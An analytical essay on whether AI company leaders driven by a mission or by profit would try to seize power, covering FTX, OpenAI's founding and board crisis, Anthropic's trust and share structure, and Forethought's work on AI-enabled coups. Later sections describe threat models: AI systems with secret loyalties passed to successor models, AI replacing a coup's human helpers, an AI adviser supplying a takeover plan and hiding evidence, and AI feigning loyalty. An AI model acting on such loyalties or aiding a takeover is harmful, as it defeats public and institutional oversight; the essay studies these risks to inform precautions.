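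FTX's collapse left customers about $8 billion short, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024, saying he had repeatedly committed perjury at his trial. An appeals court later found that he had used customers' funds as his "own personal piggy bank", spending them on property, political contributions and investments while assuring customers that their money was safe (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

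Bankman-Fried has argued that he could have paid everyone back. In June 2026, the appeals court ruled that this did not matter, given the evidence of fraud, and upheld an order that he forfeit $11 billion (Law360, *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). The latest reported step in the case came in September, when he asked the US Supreme Court for a new trial (Slashdot, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction*, 2026).

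### Whether conviction caused the fraud or excused it

The best evidence that conviction played a part is that Bankman-Fried described his attitude to risk long before he needed an excuse. Ellison's testimony suggests he said the same in private. She recalled him saying he would toss a coin that might destroy the world if winning would make the world more than twice as good. She also said he thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in his version of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Someone who believed both things would not be held back by fear of ruin or by any absolute moral limit.

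But Bankman-Fried's calculation was poor even by the standards of his own doctrine. If FTX failed, it would hurt its customers, cut off the charities that relied on it and disgrace effective altruism, as it later did. A believer who counted those losses would have wanted good odds before acting, like the second believer in the threshold model, who feared ruining the cause. So Bankman-Fried either left those losses out or badly overestimated his chances of success.

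Much of what he did also looks like ordinary fraud. He spent some of the money on expensive property in the Bahamas, and he lied in court when the money was gone and only his own freedom was at stake. In messages to a Vox journalist a few days after the collapse, he seemed to agree that his talk about ethics was largely a way to win a reputation, though he later said he meant corporate public relations in general. Alameda's position in 2022 was also much like that of the failing company that owes $100 million, so a profit-seeker in his place would have been tempted by a desperate gamble too.

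Other people in the same business committed fraud without any such philosophy, so this kind of crime does not require ideological conviction. Alex Mashinsky ran Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that told customers their deposits were safe and went bankrupt four months before FTX did. He pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 12-year sentence.

Some people who shared Bankman-Fried's beliefs did not act as he did. Alameda had hired heavily from the effective altruism movement, and in 2018 about half of its staff left after a dispute with him. Tara Mac Aulay, one of its founders, later said that she and others had left partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics. Ellison and another senior colleague who shared his ideals stayed and took part in the fraud, but they confessed and testified against him. Temperament seems to explain these differences better than doctrine does.

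The most plausible account combines the two readings. His beliefs probably made him comfortable with larger bets and gave him a reason to ignore rules that stop most people, while the lies and the misuse of deposits followed a pattern familiar from other failing financial companies. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each contributed, but his wish to do good, if sincere, did not protect anybody.

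### Bets for power

Company studies cover bets that are far smaller than an attempt to seize power. On the threshold model's logarithmic scale, a founder who settles for 52% of the fortune he might have had loses 0.28 points. The founder with $10 billion would lose 4 points if he tried to seize power and failed, or 7 if he counted the risk of prison. Someone who accepts the first loss for control may be unwilling to risk one 14 to 25 times as large. The founder who keeps his company small also knows how much he is giving up, whereas a leader who attempts a takeover may lose everything and gain nothing.

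The findings on stock options and limited liability apply better to racing to release AI models than to seizing power. They concern people who keep the gains from a risk and leave others with the losses. The head of an AI company might do this if he cut back on safety testing to release a model sooner, but he would be among the first to suffer if he tried to take over a government and failed.

Overconfidence may carry over more easily, because it affects a leader's estimate of the odds whatever his goal. The executives Malmendier and Tate studied were risking their own money as well as their shareholders', and they still overestimated what they could achieve. But boards and bankers encourage the kind of decision they were making. Nobody has shown that an executive who overpays for a rival company would also misjudge his chances against the police and the army.

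Fraud is the one common business gamble punishable by prison. Bankman-Fried committed it when he was already one of the richest people his age in the world, so neither great wealth nor the threat of a long sentence is certain to deter a founder. He may never have weighed prison against success in the way the threshold model requires, because he could tell himself at each stage that he was borrowing the money and would soon return it. The smaller gambles for control could begin the same way. An executive might hide an AI model's abilities from a regulator for a few weeks, intending to disclose them once the company was ready, and then find that he could no longer do so without admitting to a crime.

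## What AI company leaders have said and done about control

The leaders of AI companies have argued about who should control powerful AI since before most of those companies existed. A lawsuit between two of these leaders has made many of the private arguments public, so there is better evidence about OpenAI's early years than about any of its competitors.

### The founding of OpenAI and the dispute over control

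In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anybody did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought Hassabis's company, DeepMind, the year before. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology would belong to a foundation and be used for the good of the world, and Musk agreed. Under the proposal, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant when it was unclear.

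OpenAI opened that December as a nonprofit. Musk still feared DeepMind, writing in 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computers, far more than they could raise in donations, so they began to negotiate over a company that could take investors' money. Musk wanted most of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board, though he wrote that his control would "change quickly". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected in an email on 20 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they told Musk his plan gave him a path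 to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Musk had said he did not want such control, but they answered that the negotiations had shown them how much it mattered to him. As an example, they said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job.

Musk had pointed out that his co-founders could always leave. They replied that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so the threat of leaving would no longer restrain him. OpenAI's goal, they wrote in a line that Futurism quotes, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and for the same reason they did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. (Tom's Hardware attributes the remark about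 a Hassabis dictatorship to Musk, but it is his co-founders' summary of his view.)

Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all worried about a possible dictator, but they disagreed about how to prevent one. Musk wanted to take charge himself, at least for a while. Sutskever and Brockman thought nobody should rely on a leader's present intentions, because he might change his mind when he was close to absolute power.

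They also had doubts about Altman. In the same email they told him that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it was connected to his political goals (Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). The two had worked with Altman for nearly two years and could not tell what he wanted, so outsiders who have only his speeches are unlikely to do better.

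Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He later suggested attaching it to Tesla, and in February 2018 he left the board. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says the talks over a for-profit company ended because the others refused to give him full control. OpenAI wrote this while Musk was suing it, but the emails support the main point.

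Musk's departure from OpenAI could reflect either ambition or conviction. It suggests ambition because a believer should be content for the cause to win under somebody else. But Musk also told the others there that OpenAI had no chance against Google without far more money, which he thought only Tesla could supply. If he sincerely believed that, he could have left out of conviction. His demand was not a gamble for control in the sense used here, because he made it openly, in a lawful negotiation, and risked little by asking.

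### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had funded with $38 million into a business for their own benefit. According to Ruwitch (2026), he asked the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk would not have received that money, which counts against greed as his motive. But he owned a competing company, xAI, that stood to gain from OpenAI's difficulties. In February 2025 he also led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the company, but OpenAI's board refused.

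The case made private writing public. The most revealing was Brockman's journal from 2017, in which the founder who had warned Musk about dictatorship also asked himself what would take him to a fortune of $1 billion. He also doubted whether it would be honest to force Musk out and then change OpenAI's structure. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted snippets without their context. That may be fair, but OpenAI chose its extracts from Musk's emails in the same way.

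Several former colleagues described Altman as untruthful at the three-week trial in Oakland, California, where hours of questioning concerned his honesty, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial*. Dishonesty would be worrying in anyone with great power, but it would not show whether Altman wants money, power or the success of a mission.

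On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken their promises. Musk's lead lawyer answered "Appeal", and the rest of his team told the court they were preserving the right to do so (IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*). Unless an appeals court revives the case, no court will decide who was right about the mission.

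### The board that fired Altman, and what became of the nonprofit

In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's board could fire him and that this was important. He had also told the US Senate that he held no equity in the company. Five months after the interview, the board fired him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Sutskever was one of the directors who voted for the dismissal. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he had sent other directors a long memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". But within days he reversed his position and signed a letter in which more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Many of the employees were loyal to Altman or to their work. But they had also been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they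 would have lost that chance if the company had collapsed.

Conviction was strongest on the board's side. When executives warned that firing Altman might destroy OpenAI, the director Helen Toner reportedly answered that even this could be consistent with the mission. A profit-seeking board would have been very unlikely to say that. Conviction led the directors to take a large risk to limit a leader's power, and they failed because almost everyone else had more to lose than they did. The legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if his staff and his main supplier of computing can follow him.

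A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board. OpenAI's nonprofit had governed the company since 2019 and was to receive any profits above a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

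The version completed in October 2025 removed the cap and gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Altman therefore remains formally easy to dismiss, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves.

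### Anthropic's founders and their trust

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that they thought refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. The founders hoped to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would have to compete with it on safety.

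Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, has trustees with no financial stake in the company (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). The trustees choose their own successors.

The November 2026 share offering left the trust's majority in place but increased the founders' power over everything else. Before the offering, the trust elected four of the seven directors, ordinary shareholders elected two and another group of investors elected one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the founders now hold their majority of the general vote through a single special share, which lets them fill the other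 three seats. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that it was meant to protect the founders from shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*).

No founder controls the special share alone. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, its votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To direct the share's votes, Amodei therefore needs the agreement of at least three of the other six founders, one of whom is his sister. The share also lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

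This arrangement would protect leaders from shareholders equally well whether they wanted to give up revenue for safety or simply to keep their jobs. The trust is the main safeguard against self-interested leaders, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it. OpenAI's directors were defeated because employees rejected their decision. If Anthropic's trustees ever acted against Amodei, they too would need employees to accept the decision, and many of those employees are newly rich in Anthropic shares.

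### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. They reportedly made the sale conditional on a ban on military uses and an outside ethics board, then spent years negotiating for more independence, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google ended those talks in 2021. OpenAI's founders had feared that Hassabis would become a dictator, but he now has less formal control than most of his rivals because he works for Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose managers can replace him. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

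Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems for six months. He may have expected others to ignore the letter, in which case he was acting as he had in 2015, when he co-founded OpenAI. xAI began as a benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026.

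In a 2025 essay, Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and warned against companies that wanted to direct the technology centrally. He holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot dismiss him. In 2015 he promised to give away 99% of his shares, and the next year Meta proposed a new class of non-voting stock that would have let him do this without losing control. Meta withdrew the proposal in 2017 after shareholders sued. Anthropic's special share similarly lets its founders give away their stock and keep control, although seven people have to share that control.

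| Leader | Control given up | Who can dismiss him |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | Held no equity as of 2023 | Directors appointed by the nonprofit |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Most board seats, to the trust | The board |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Ownership, in 2014 | Alphabet's managers |
| Musk (xAI) | None of importance | In practice, nobody |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | None of importance | In practice, nobody |

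Of these five men, Zuckerberg talks least about catastrophe and has the firmest hold on his company. That is closer to the reverse of what we would expect if conviction made leaders seek control. But five cases are too few to prove much, and much of the difference depends on when each man needed other people's money. Zuckerberg had a hugely profitable business before he took up superintelligence, while Hassabis had to sell DeepMind to Google.

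### The claim that somebody worse would win

In the threshold model, a leader who expects a worse rival to win has less to lose by gambling. All the founders discussed here have given a version of this reason for building AI. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to keep Google from being first. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they thought they could do the work more safely. Musk then started xAI as an alternative to both, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

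Each new company may have been more careful than the ones it was meant to counter, but it also added a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams make a race more dangerous if the teams care enough about who wins. The founders of a third or fourth company would then have to be much more careful than their rivals to offset the added danger.

In 2015 the rival was Google, and now it is more often China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. China is easier to take seriously as a rival than Google was, because it is a dictatorship and its companies are close behind. Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

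The risk that a worse rival will win does not always justify racing. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also wants to keep China from winning. But he recommends pausing immediately and trying to negotiate an international slowdown, then returning to racing only if China refuses. People with the same fear can therefore disagree about whether there is time for a deal.

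OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The promise is one test of whether a leader sincerely cares about the result, because a leader who wanted to be in charge would keep finding reasons why no rival qualified. Nobody has yet invoked it, although several companies now say they are close to systems that surpass people. Those claims make its disuse slightly stronger evidence of a desire for control, though each company can honestly doubt the others' values.

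### The training delay of November 2026

Amodei's November essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and guard it better against theft. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

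*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks its model slightly understates the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, putting off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it remained in place throughout the period in which AI increasingly automates that research.

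Both estimates could be right, because they measure different things. A six-week delay may be a real sacrifice for a company that could lose customers to a competitor, and still do almost nothing for everybody else. The sacrifice matters more than the effect for judging a leader's motives, and there is some reason to doubt that the sacrifice was large. Parekh (2026), citing a Reuters report, notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to be very costly. Outsiders also cannot know whether the model would have been ready for training in November anyway.

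Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. It is short by Amodei's own standard, since he thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. He would argue that a company that waits that long alone falls behind, but a leader who had no wish to slow down at all could give the same defence.

Still, Anthropic did more than its prospectus had led people to expect. Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing in October that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later it slowed down a little on its own.

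### Whether to hand decisions to AI

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, started a dispute on 25 November 2026 over whether people should eventually let superintelligent AI make important decisions for them. Anonymous sources told Mills that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. A company slide from several years earlier, revealed in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

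Mills also collected Amodei's public remarks. Amodei told The New York Times in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

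Two of his rivals had recently argued the opposite, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "agency over the future".

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposed, and letting it drive a car or design a drug. He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without making their products any different (Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic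 chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's distinction fits most of the quotations, since trusting a machine to drive is very different from being ruled by one. It fits less well with his idea of AI systems deciding how to share out a society's wealth, which is a large part of what governments do, though he had presented that idea only as a possibility.

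The dispute bears only indirectly on whether a leader would take control himself. A leader who thought a wise AI should govern might not count installing one as seizing power, even though his own company had trained it and chosen its aims. A commitment to legitimate democratic processes would rule out installing it, if he kept to that commitment. Talk of human agency rules out little, because a leader who used obedient AI to take over a country would be keeping a human in charge.

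### Why statements are weak evidence

Everyone in the November dispute stood to gain from what they said. Polls show wide public unease about AI, so Altman and Wang gained by defending human control. Amodei was writing six days after his company's shares began trading, on a day when they had fallen below the offer price. They may all have been sincere, but they would probably have said much the same if they were not.

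One of the released emails shows how idealism can help a company hire. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk and the others that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The founders may well have believed in openness, but they also knew it helped them recruit. Altman had written on his blog in 2013 that the most successful founders set out to create something closer to a religion than a company. Warnings about danger may also help a company by leading to rules that burden smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking such "regulatory capture".

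Leaders also adjust what they say to suit their audience. Amodei discusses catastrophe at length in his essays. Anthropic also warns of "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, but Mowshowitz found that it did so only briefly and tried to sound as normal as possible. He thought the company even played down its willingness to pay for safety. A company that described itself only to win investors would probably do the same, so the prospectus is no better a guide to its leaders' beliefs than the essays.

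An action is better evidence of conviction when someone with other motives would not have taken it. Altman chose to hold no equity in OpenAI, which is hard to explain if he mainly wanted money. In February 2026, Anthropic took what was probably the most expensive stand by any of these companies when it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business well beyond the department.

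Even so, costly acts are much better at ruling out greed than at ruling out a wish for control. A company that defies a government over surveillance shows that it has principles, but also that its leaders will resist the state when they are sure they are right. Anthropic resisted lawfully, by refusing a contract and going to court, and most people would want a company to be able to do that. Only acts that let somebody else overrule the leader would count against a wish for control. Creating Anthropic's trust was one such act, but the founders' special share, created five years after the company, suggests the opposite.

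No leading AI company has a leader who plainly wanted only money, so these men cannot be compared with one. Zuckerberg comes closest, since he runs an advertising business and seldom speaks of saving the world. Yet in 2025 he said he would rather risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence, which suggests that he does not judge outcomes only by his wealth. Alphabet is an ordinary profit-making company, but the head of its AI laboratory is a scientist who spent years trying to make the laboratory more independent of Alphabet. People who cared only about money had little reason to enter the field before about 2020, because it had hardly any revenue. Those who joined later are mostly investors, suppliers and employees, who do not decide what the models are for.

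## Published arguments about which AI leaders would try to take control

AI leaders' words and actions are weak evidence of who might seize power, so published arguments usually start from what a leader could do if he wanted to. The fullest account is Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In long interviews about the report, Davidson says more about the people who might attempt a coup.

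### How AI could replace a plotter's helpers

A coup can succeed with only a tenth of the army if the rest stand aside. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or gather the generals, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

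Even a tenth of an army is many people, and any of them could refuse or warn the government. The new rulers also need officials and workers afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many people disliked how it ran the country. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove both obstacles by doing the work of soldiers, officials and everybody else.

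Forethought names three risk factors. "Singular loyalty" means AI systems openly obey one person, as military robots might if their makers trained them to follow the head of state's orders. "Secret loyalty" means they seem to serve the public but really serve one person. "Exclusive access" means only a few people can use the most capable AI, for example to design weapons, break into computers or plan a political campaign. Secret loyalties would be easiest to introduce once AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because each generation could pass its loyalty to the next without any engineer taking part.

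A head of state could demand loyal robots openly, on the grounds that he commands the armed forces. The head of an AI company can use the newest models before anyone else, but he would have to hide any loyalty he built into them, which Davidson considers a serious obstacle. Somebody might find the evidence years later by testing a stored copy of a model. Armed forces would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and giving one man control of them all might be very hard while the military was checking for foreign sabotage.

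### Motives and likelihood

Forethought lists three possible motives leaders could have for seizing power: personal glory, an ideology, and the belief that catastrophe will follow if they don't. A mission-driven leader could have either of the last two. Forethought does not estimate how many leaders have any of these motives, but argues that the danger is serious enough to justify precautions.

Davidson doubts that most people who try to seize power would plan to from the start. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in April 2025, he described a leader who keeps seeking a little more influence to achieve his aims and realizes only late that he could take over completely. By then, his AI adviser may be offering him a nearly foolproof plan and a way to destroy the evidence. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politicians and business people in modern democracies do not seem to think about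 coups. Davidson answered that they have no use for such thoughts now, because a coup would fail and even considering one could get them into trouble. He said more people might start to consider a coup if AI made success likely.

He declined to give 80,000 Hours a probability for the United States, but said he could not be confident it was below 1%. He gave AXRP an estimate of about 10%, but called the number "very made up". In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), the 10% estimate covers 30 years.

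Davidson thinks it quite likely that company leaders will use AI to gain some extra influence. He says Musk, for example, altered the instructions given to xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make it promote political views Musk liked. Davidson is less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into an AI, or that it would work. He suggested a chance of about 40% for each of two such steps, which makes 16% for both. He added that the total should perhaps be higher, because a head of state might stage the coup instead.

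Motives mainly affect whether a leader decides to try to take control. If an attempt had a 40% chance of success, and conviction raised the chance that a leader tries from 40% to 60%, the chance of a successful coup would rise from 16% to 24%. If conviction instead lowered the chance of trying to 20%, the chance of a successful coup would fall to 8%. Nobody has measured the size or direction of this effect. Guesses by AI Futures Project staff of the chance that a chief executive becomes dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over, range from 2% to 20%.

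### Why a mission might make a leader more dangerous

The idealistic chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario expects the government to nationalize his company, regulate it out of existence or misuse AI for political ends. Before officials can intervene, he has an AI system build a secret loyalty into the company's models. This seems to him like a precaution because he puts off deciding whether to use it. But his hunger for power is a premise of the scenario, so the scenario is not evidence that idealism alone would lead anyone to do this, and a profit-seeker would also fear losing his company to the government.

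Belief in a mission could make it easier to recruit helpers. Wiblin suggested that helpers might not think they were helping one man seize power, because they could tell themselves at each stage that they were making the world better. Forethought imagines a similar case in which a few army officers stage a coup because they are convinced that the civilian government is about to ruin national security. But Atran's research suggests that devoted followers may also turn on a leader who compromises.

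A leader who thinks the whole future is at stake can justify almost any means of protecting it. Wiblin put a version of this argument to Davidson, asking whether it would be so bad for a small group to take over if humanity was otherwise on a poor course. Davidson replied that when power is widely shared, people with different values can bargain and each get much of what they want, and that competition between ideas has helped moral progress. Someone who believes in a vast future should worry about losing both, especially since Forethought thinks AI could keep a coup's leaders in power indefinitely. Wiblin pointed out that a ruler might instead ask a superhuman AI what was right. But nothing would oblige the ruler to ask, or to accept an answer he disliked.

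Fear of catastrophe also gives leaders a respectable reason to keep powerful AI to themselves. Davidson warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that companies might withhold their best models from the public on the grounds that the models were dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected partners, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their defences first. This is close to what Forethought recommends for models with such abilities, and it probably made everyone safer, but it also let a private company decide which organisations could use the model to protect themselves.

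AI leaders disagree about this danger. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, fear that concentrated control would empower a small group of gatekeepers, while Amodei and his allies are more afraid of powerful capabilities spreading. Zuckerberg and Huang's argument supports releasing models that anyone can download and run, which would make exclusive access harder. But nobody can recall such a model if it proves dangerous. Huang also sells chips to the people who would run such models, and Zuckerberg has not offered to give up his control of Meta.

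### Why a mission might make a leader safer

Some leaders care about preventing tyranny, whoever the tyrant is. Forethought points out that if a president made government AI systems loyal to himself, his successors could demand the same, so a president who feared future tyranny might prefer strict rules for everyone. It compares this with George Washington's decision not to seek a third term. Washington had led a successful armed rebellion, so even a victorious revolutionary can give up power. But he could expect to live safely under his successor. A leader who thinks his rivals will ignore the rules has less reason to follow Washington's example.

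Axios reported in September 2026 that several AI leaders and researchers were urging governments, rival companies and outside institutions to impose limits on the whole field, themselves included. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". One would expect such appeals from people who care more about the result than about being in charge. A critic could reply that they give up little by asking for a law that may never pass.

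Accepting limits inside the company would be more convincing. Davidson wants companies to monitor how their employees, including the most senior, use powerful models, and to keep almost everyone away from versions that will help with any request. Wiblin objected that only companies with harmless leaders would adopt such rules. Davidson was more hopeful because he expects most of the dangerous leaders to move towards a coup gradually. A leader who has not yet thought of seizing power has no reason to resist a sensible security measure, and he will find it harder to remove once it is routine or required by law.

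A mission-driven leader who worries about AI escaping human control also has a reason to hesitate before seizing power. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, noted that the heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives. He asked why one of them would stage a coup if there was even a one-in-twenty chance that his supposedly loyal AI was pursuing its own ends. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that an AI loyal to its master would look the same as one that plans to discard him later.

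Davidson was not convinced at first, because a company that releases a model has already accepted some risk that it is untrustworthy, and he saw no reason why training it to be loyal to one person should add much. But he agreed with Filan that a plotter would want to spread his AI through the army and the economy faster than he otherwise would, and that a leader who feared losing control of AI would be reluctant to do so. This fear most restrains leaders who are content with the way things are going. In the threshold model, a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI would raise the threshold of the believer who fears a rival only from 14% to 15%.

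Davidson also told 80,000 Hours that people who choose to seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic or Machiavellian. If he is right, personality may matter more than ideology, and a sincere altruist should be less likely than average to attempt a takeover. But he offered no data, and people with these traits can also sincerely believe in a cause.

### Whether a profit-seeker would try

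Companies have helped to overthrow governments for money, but only rarely. Davidson's example is the "banana republics", poor countries where rich American companies had great influence and a fruit company arranged a military coup to protect its interests. The company wanted a friendlier government and did not need to rule the country itself.

Arms manufacturers are a more reassuring comparison. They make the weapons a coup would require, but Davidson knows of none that has staged one. One reason he gives is that weapons have needed soldiers to use them, and soldiers in countries like the United States are strongly committed to the law. The other is that armies buy from several manufacturers, which would have to conspire together. Both protections could disappear if autonomous weapons replaced soldiers and a single company's AI designed most of them. Manufacturers may therefore have lacked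 the opportunity for a coup as much as the interest.

Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who ran Russia's Wagner mercenary group, mutinied against the state in June 2023. He sent his fighters towards Moscow but called them back within a day, and he died in a plane crash two months later. He was already rich, so money alone does not explain the mutiny. But the defence ministry was trying to take control of his fighters, and he stood to lose his private army if he did nothing. A profit-seeking AI leader who faced nationalization might also feel that he had little to lose.

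The desire for profit can gradually lead a group to break the law, even without a noble cause. Davidson and Wiblin discussed Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly during official tests and much less cleanly on the road. Many employees must have known, and Wiblin guessed that the company had reached that point step by step. But Volkswagen's staff were cheating a regulator to sell cars, and they could not have expected the same colleagues to help them overthrow a government.

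When AI companies compete for customers, a leader who wants profit usually earns more by selling access to his best models than by hoarding them. Forethought warns that this incentive to share would weaken if one project had no competitors. Even then, a leader who wanted only money could legally charge monopoly prices, which would be much safer than attempting a coup.

### AI leaders compared with revolutionaries

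Colgan's research suggests that revolutionary leaders are dangerous because of how they reached power and how little restrains them afterwards. AI leaders resemble them much more in some of these respects than in others.

AI leaders differ most from revolutionaries in how they came to power. AI founders also succeeded at something risky, but they did it by persuading investors, researchers and customers, and they risked money and reputation rather than their lives. Nothing in that process favours people who are willing to use violence, so we should expect the average AI leader to be less inclined to attempt a coup than the average revolutionary was.

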